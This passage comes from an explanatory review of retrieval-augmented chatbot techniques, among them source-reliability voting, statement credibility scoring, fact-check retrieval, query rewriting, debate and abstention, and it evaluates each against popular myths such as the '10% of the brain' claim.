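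A system could instead discard documents with low credibility labels. Pan and colleagues argue against this because a wrong label could remove a useful document. Their trained model did better than other models that received only the remaining documents, but that comparison changed both the model and the method. *ReliableRAG* compared the two approaches using the same model, Llama 3 8B, and credibility scores from another model. On one set of questions, Llama answered 38.6% correctly when the system discarded low-scoring documents and 38.5% when it kept them and showed Llama the scores.

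The labels in the fake news test were always right about the source, so the results are a best case. A model that learned to follow labels closely might be more likely to repeat a myth found on a reputable publisher's page.

### Weighted voting across sources

A model that reads ten pages together can lose track of which claim came from where. RA-RAG, the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, avoids this by having the model answer the question separately from each source. It estimates the sources' reliability beforehand, by the kind of repeated cross-checking used in truth discovery. When a user asks a question, it goes through four steps:

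1. Starting with the most reliable source, the model answers the question using only that source's documents.
2. A second model checks whether the documents support the answer, and replaces it with "I don't know" if they don't.
3. The system stops when four sources have given an answer, and groups answers that mean the same thing.
4. It adds up the weights of the sources behind each answer, and returns the answer with the highest total.

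The check in step 2 prevents the model from attributing its own stored answer to a source. Without it, Llama 3 8B still gave the right answer 26% of the time and a made-up one 23% of the time when the documents were irrelevant to the question. The check reduced both figures to between 4% and 5%. If a model's stored answer were the brain myth, the check should stop the model from counting an irrelevant page as a vote for the myth.

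The researchers tested RA-RAG on three standard sets of trivia questions. In the hardest version, nine artificial sources each had documents for about 60% of the questions. Reliable sources were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. The table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, the set of real Google queries. The model was right 25.3% of the time without retrieval.

| Unreliable sources, out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Simple majority vote | RA-RAG |
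|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a version that used the sources' true reliabilities. It was still right more than half the time when seven of the nine sources were unreliable, but the way the errors were planted made this easier. GPT-4o-mini had written nine different wrong answers to each question, and each unreliable source was given one at random, so the false votes were split among several answers while the true votes all went to one.

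A popular myth would concentrate the false votes on one answer. With seven unreliable sources, about 3.9 sources on average would give the myth and 1.5 the truth. The cross-checking would probably rate the wrong sources as reliable, as it did with the three teaching blogs and the neurologist. *CrEst* (2025) also estimates credibility from agreement between documents, so a widely shared error could distort its estimates in the same way.

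The formula for the weights creates another difficulty. If w is a source's estimated reliability, its weight is

v = Nw − 1,

where N is the number of sources, which stands for the largest possible number of different answers. Suppose the system has correctly estimated the reliability of each teaching blog as 0.6 and the neurologist's as 0.9. With four sources, each blog's weight is 4 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.4, and the neurologist's is 2.6. The three blogs win by 4.2 to 2.6, and the system repeats the myth.

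But the question of whether people use only 10% of their brains has just two possible answers. Setting N to 2 gives each blog a weight of 0.2 and the neurologist 0.8, which beats the blogs' combined 0.6. Even good reliability estimates can therefore lead to the wrong answer if the weights don't suit the question.

The researchers also tested the reliability estimates, but not the complete system, on real claims. They collected 492 claims by two politicians from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and 244 posts from an X account that shares breaking news. GPT-4o-mini judged each claim using the top 20 results from Google News.

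The estimates were fairly close to the truth. For example, the system estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, and the actual share was 16.5%. It judged 94.9% of that politician's claims correctly, but always answering "false" would have scored 83.5%. Accuracy was lower for the X account (79.5%), which the researchers attribute to a shortage of other reports on recent events. The claims were in the news, and fact-checkers had already examined many of them, so the results may not apply to an old myth that newspapers seldom discuss.

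### Scoring each statement

A reliable source can make a false statement, and an unreliable page can contain true ones. *ReliableRAG* therefore scores individual statements instead of whole sources or documents. It first has a language model break each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A second model, the evaluator, gives each statement a credibility score from 0 to 10. The system then ranks the statements by

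score = α · similarity to the query + (1 − α) · credibility,

with α set to 0.4, so credibility counts for more than similarity. From the highest-ranked statements, a third model builds chains of reasoning one step at a time, keeping the most probable chains at each step. The model that writes the final answer can receive the statements in these chains instead of the original documents.

The test used 1,000 questions from each of three sets of multi-step questions. The main comparison added one false document per question. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave exactly the expected answer. Under "ideal scores", Wikipedia documents scored 10 and false documents 1.

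| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval, one false document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Ideal scores shown in the prompt | 48.4% | 30.7% | 20.1% |
| ReliableRAG with ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| Evaluator's scores shown in the prompt | 38.5% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG with evaluator's scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |

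One false document greatly reduced accuracy, and showing the model ideal scores was enough to recover most or all of the loss. ReliableRAG did even better, partly because its chains of statements help with multi-step questions. Its advantage over showing the scores was smaller when they came from the evaluator, as they would in practice, and was less than two points on HotpotQA.

*ReliableRAG* also reports that the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Pan and colleagues' method gave exactly the expected answer to only 5.8% of the HotpotQA questions, even with ideal scores. It attributes the low figure to the long explanations the model adds. Pan and colleagues had counted an answer as right if it contained the expected words anywhere, and reported 50.9% for the same model on HotpotQA without planted falsehoods. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

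The planted falsehoods don't closely resemble popular myths, although one imitates a debunking page. It claims that, contrary to popular belief, a deal between Walt Disney and the University of Oregon featured Mickey Mouse, not Donald Duck. The system recorded the true account as a "popular misconception", as the false document had described it, but still answered correctly using statements from Wikipedia.

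The evaluator is instructed to judge each statement from its internal knowledge. This can work for planted errors, which probably weren't in the evaluator's training data, but with imitative falsehoods it has the same weakness as ranking pages by a predicted answer. Suppose credibility runs from 0 to 1, the brain myth has a similarity of 0.9 to the query, and the correction has a similarity of 0.8. If the evaluator has learned the myth as fact and rates its credibility 1 and the correction's 0, the myth scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.96 and the correction scores 0.32. If it has learned that the myth is false and reverses those ratings, the myth scores 0.36 and the correction 0.92.

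A small model could answer questions using scores from a separate, more knowledgeable evaluator. In a simplified version of ReliableRAG, replacing the evaluator, GLM-4-Flash, with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B, raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%. Because the system scores statements before anyone asks a question, a slow evaluator would not delay the answer. That works for a fixed collection of documents, but a chatbot that searches the live web would have to score new pages while the user waits.

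## What else can be done at the moment of answering?

A system can also keep its ranking as it is and change what it searches for, how it reads the results, or whether it answers. Most of these remedies need extra searches or model calls, and researchers have tested few of them on popular myths.

### Supplying a fact-check

The most direct remedy is to give the model a page that someone has already checked. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact. The models had to predict PolitiFact's rating of each claim, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or reply that they lacked the information. Some models could search the web. In another condition, the researchers gave models the closest matches to each claim from a database of 24,451 summaries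 of PolitiFact articles. The table shows how often three of the models predicted the right rating.

| Model | No help | Web search | Six summaries | Web search and six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |

Without help, these models did about as well as a program that always answers "False", which would score 31%. Web search greatly helped the OpenAI models but not Gemini, which almost never cited a page.

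The summaries worked so well partly because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of the claims, the matching summary was among the six, so the model mostly had to recognise the claim and copy the rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their access to the right information, not by their reasoning. But because the summaries included the verdict, the test can't show how well a model would reason from evidence that doesn't include one.

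This remedy works only if a fact-check exists and the search can find it, so it can't help with a new rumour. DeVerna and colleagues add that a larger collection would have to cover many subjects, stay up to date and deal with conflicting evidence. Old myths should be easier to cover than political news, because they change slowly and the famous ones already have good refutations. Matching the question to the right page may be harder. For example, a teacher who asks for exercises to unlock the idle 90% of students' brains needs the page on the 10% myth, but the question is about exercises.

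### Searching against the first answer

If there is no curated page, the system can still search in different words. The table shows some ways to rewrite the teacher's question, "Since students use only 10% of their brains, which exercises would unlock the other 90%?"

| Approach | Search query |
|---|---|
| Keep the premise | exercises to unlock the other 90% of the brain |
| Ask neutrally | how much of their brains do people use |
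| Look for a refutation | evidence against the claim that people use only 10% of their brains |
| Split into parts | do brain scans show inactive areas; does damage to any part of the brain cause problems; do brain-training exercises help students learn |

The neutral query removes the premise, while the opposing query adds words that a debunking page is likely to contain. If the claim is true, an opposing query can backfire because it favours pages by people who deny it. For example, searching for evidence against the safety of a vaccine will find many anti-vaccination pages. Running both kinds of query reduces this risk but doubles the number of searches. Xiao and Yu also found that looking for contrary evidence doesn't help every model.

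In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that prompting people to allow for their narrow search terms did little. People revised their beliefs more when a search engine or chatbot gave them broader results. According to PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*, participants also rated the chatbot's broader answers as equally useful and relevant. But the revised beliefs may not be more accurate. For example, a chatbot that listed arguments for and against the brain myth could make someone who correctly rejects it less sure.

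Huang and Deng (2026), in *CounterRefine*, use the model's draft answer to write the next search:

1. The model drafts an answer from up to five search extracts.
2. The system searches again for the question, and for the question plus the draft answer. If the question asks for a person, place, date or number, it also searches for the draft answer alone.
3. The model reads all the extracts and either keeps the draft or proposes a revision with a quotation to support it.
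4. Fixed rules reject revisions that have the wrong form or too little wording in common with the quotation.

One question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The draft answer was Collin Roesler, but the second round of searches found a list of winners that named Annick Bricaud.

On 4,326 short factual questions, this raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% for GPT-5. In the Claude run, it improved 180 answers and made eight worse. Each question took three or four searches and two model calls, instead of one of each. On 300 other questions, Huang and Deng also compared several variants, including one that repeated the original query and one that only reconsidered the draft. The variants scored similarly, so the test doesn't show how much the new queries contributed.

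The rules that prevent bad revisions could also prevent the system from correcting a myth. Suppose someone asks how much of their brains people use, and the draft answer is "10%". Because the question contains "how much", the rules require any revision to contain a number. The system would therefore reject "virtually all of it" and return "10%".

The instructions in *Return or Revise?* (2026) have a similar weakness. They tell the model to keep its draft if the evidence conflicts, and never to answer "unknown". Since search results about a popular myth often conflict, a model whose draft repeats the myth would keep it.

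### Splitting a claim into parts

Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, describe an early system that splits a claim into several searches. The main model has no internet access. It writes one query at a time, and a second model searches the web and returns a summary. The main model can repeat this any number of times before judging the claim true or false. To check one statement about oil prices, for example, it planned searches for the prices in June 2008 and March 2022, and began with the earlier date.

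The second model never receives the original claim. This could help with a myth, because a query such as "do brain scans show inactive areas" doesn't include the 10% figure.

The researchers tested the system on 588 PolitiFact statements and measured macro F1, which gives equal weight to identifying true statements and false ones. Searching raised GPT-4's score from 58.9% to 71.7% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 64.1% to 71.3%, but slightly lowered the score of Vicuna, a small open model. A chatbot that received the whole statement and ran its own search scored 63.9%. With a different search engine, GPT-4 scored 70.3%, or 66.9% when the researchers blocked PolitiFact's website. The benefit of searching therefore didn't come entirely from finding the published fact-check, although the margins of error are wide.

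The system may do less for popular myths. Searching made no difference on statements that were clear without further context, and the brain myth is one of those. It also didn't help on FEVER-v2, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, where GPT-4 scored 84.7% without searching. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen those Wikipedia pages in training, as they will have seen pages about famous myths.

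Retrieving more pages per query isn't a reliable substitute for better queries. Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results per search from five to 20 for two agents that had started with a wrong answer. Of the documents containing the answer, the share that the agents' searches found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0).

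### Grading pages before the model reads them

In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to grade each retrieved document by its relevance to the question. The system then does one of three things:

- If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, it labels the retrieval "correct". It cuts the documents into strips of a few sentences and removes the irrelevant strips.
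- If every document scores below a lower threshold, it labels the retrieval "incorrect", discards the documents and searches the web, preferring sites such as Wikipedia.
- In all other cases, it labels the retrieval "ambiguous" and uses both the documents and the web.

Grading adds little delay. Generating an answer took about 0.51 seconds with grading, compared with 0.36 without it, not counting retrieval. With one version of Llama 2, accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 52.8% to 59.8%. Adding web results to every question without grading raised it to only 53.8%, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more pages.

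On PubHealth, a set of true-or-false health claims, the same model's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 75.6%. That seems promising for medical myths, but random guessing would score about 50%, so the low starting score was probably due to trouble with the task's format as well as false beliefs. The standard version of Llama 2 improved from 48.9% to 59.5%.

The label "correct" is misleading because the grader scores passages for relevance, not truth. Yan and colleagues trained it to give high scores to passages from the Wikipedia page on the question's subject and low scores to other search results. The grader could therefore label a page that repeats the brain myth "correct", and the system would skip the web search that might have found a refutation.

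Cutting pages into strips also creates a risk that the grader will keep the strip of a debunking page that states the myth and remove the one that refutes it. A grader could judge truth instead, but it would need to have the answer already, like the evaluator in *ReliableRAG*.

### One agent for each document

When a model reads all the pages together, it can favor the most frequent answer and overlook the others. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, try to prevent this by giving each document to a separate agent. The agents are copies of the same model, and each one first answers using only its document. Another copy, the aggregator, compares their answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The agents read this and either defend or revise their answers. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three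 rounds.

The researchers also built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions with an average of 5.5 documents each. Some questions have several right answers. For example, if the question is what year Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, while a planted document gives 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no planted wrong answer. The table compares debate with ordinary retrieval on RAMDocs and on FaithEval, where the documents conflict but each question has one right answer.

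| Model | FaithEval, ordinary retrieval | FaithEval, debate | RAMDocs, ordinary retrieval | RAMDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Debate helped much more on FaithEval than on RAMDocs. In another test, Wang and colleagues added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. Ordinary retrieval's score fell by 46%. Debate also did worse as they added more false documents, but it still scored higher than ordinary retrieval.

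Debate also needs much more compute than ordinary retrieval. With ten pages and three rounds, it takes up to 33 model calls (ten agents and one aggregator per round) instead of one.

A debunking page should have an advantage in a debate, since it gives reasons and most pages that repeat the brain myth don't. But if eight of ten pages repeat the myth, the aggregator will still receive eight answers for it. The aggregator and the agents are also copies of one model, so if that model has learned the myth as fact, they will all tend to rate it as plausible. And because the system is designed to keep several answers to an ambiguous question, it might present "10%" and "virtually all" as equally valid.

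### Asking the chatbot to look again

Users can also ask for a second pass themselves. Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy researcher, recommends entering the claim first and then asking a neutral question about the evidence. For the running example, the question would be "What is the evidence for and against people using only 10% of their brains?" Caulfield uses the first answer to give the chatbot context, and often doesn't read it.

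In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield bases this advice on more than a thousand tests done while working with Google on teaching materials for its AI Mode. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, and questions about evidence helped most. The size of the effect is unknown because Caulfield gives no figures and used a self-built program to grade the answers.

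*Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) describes one of Caulfield's examples, a photo said to show the wartime pilot Shirley Slade. AI Mode usually identified the misinformation but occasionally repeated it as fact. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against, the answer began neutrally and concluded that the photo was fake. Since the first answer varied between attempts, a single example can't show how much the follow-up helped.

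In a very small test, Caulfield found that "Are you sure?" is a worse follow-up. It expresses doubt without asking for evidence, so a model may abandon a correct answer. The company TELUS Digital tried this and similar challenges on 200 maths and reasoning questions, according to Digital Journal. GPT-5.2 sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one, while Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its right answers and corrected some mistakes.

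A follow-up in the same conversation also leaves the first answer in the model's input. In Pagadala and colleagues' test with passages that lacked the answer, 59% of the models' definite answers repeated an earlier mistake even when the model had first stated that mistake with some doubt. A new conversation would avoid this but lose the context that Caulfield considers useful.

*How structuring AI-assisted search as a "narrated exploration" got better answers* describes a tool Caulfield has since built. Its "another round" button runs new searches for evidence that conflicts with the tool's first conclusion. Huang and Deng's method is similar and has the clearest measured benefit of any second pass discussed here, but they tested it on ordinary factual questions, not myths.

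### Declining to answer, or adding a warning

If the evidence is thin, a model can report that instead of answering. Some models do this much more often than others. The table shows how often four open models declined to answer in Pagadala and colleagues' main experiment, both when the supplied passages contained the answer and when they didn't.

| Model | Declined, passages without the answer | Declined, passages with the answer |
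|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 41.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Three of the models hardly ever declined when the answer was there, and declined far more often when it was missing. But the experiment used only questions that each model had answered wrongly from memory, so it can't measure how many right answers a model would withhold by declining. Models in DeVerna and colleagues' test were less selective about when to answer: they rated about 90% of the claims, and often did so even when the matching summary was missing.

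The cost of declining depends on how good the model's own answer would have been. Let p be the probability that this answer is right, G the good that a right answer does, and L the harm that a wrong one does. Declining is the better choice only if

(1 − p)L > pG.

Without retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 92% of the myths in Koopman and Zuccon's test. If it declined to answer 100 such questions because the search results were poor, it would avoid eight wrong answers but withhold 92 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 11.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the threshold is 1.5 times. Having every model decline when search results are poor would therefore suit obscure rumours better than famous myths.

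A warning has less of a downside because the user still gets an answer. If a user asks whether the NeuroTen course works, a chatbot could say that it found only the company's own pages and that there is no idle 90% of the brain. A search engine's warning banner could prompt the chatbot to do this if the engine passed the warning on to it. But users might learn to ignore warnings if they see too many, just as they might with needless challenges to sound questions.

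The warning also needs to come early. Meta AI raised doubts about the story of Ukrainian soldiers in France only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. Morgan Wack told NPR that a late caveat is better than none, but doubted that it excuses making the user scroll through several repetitions of the falsehood first.
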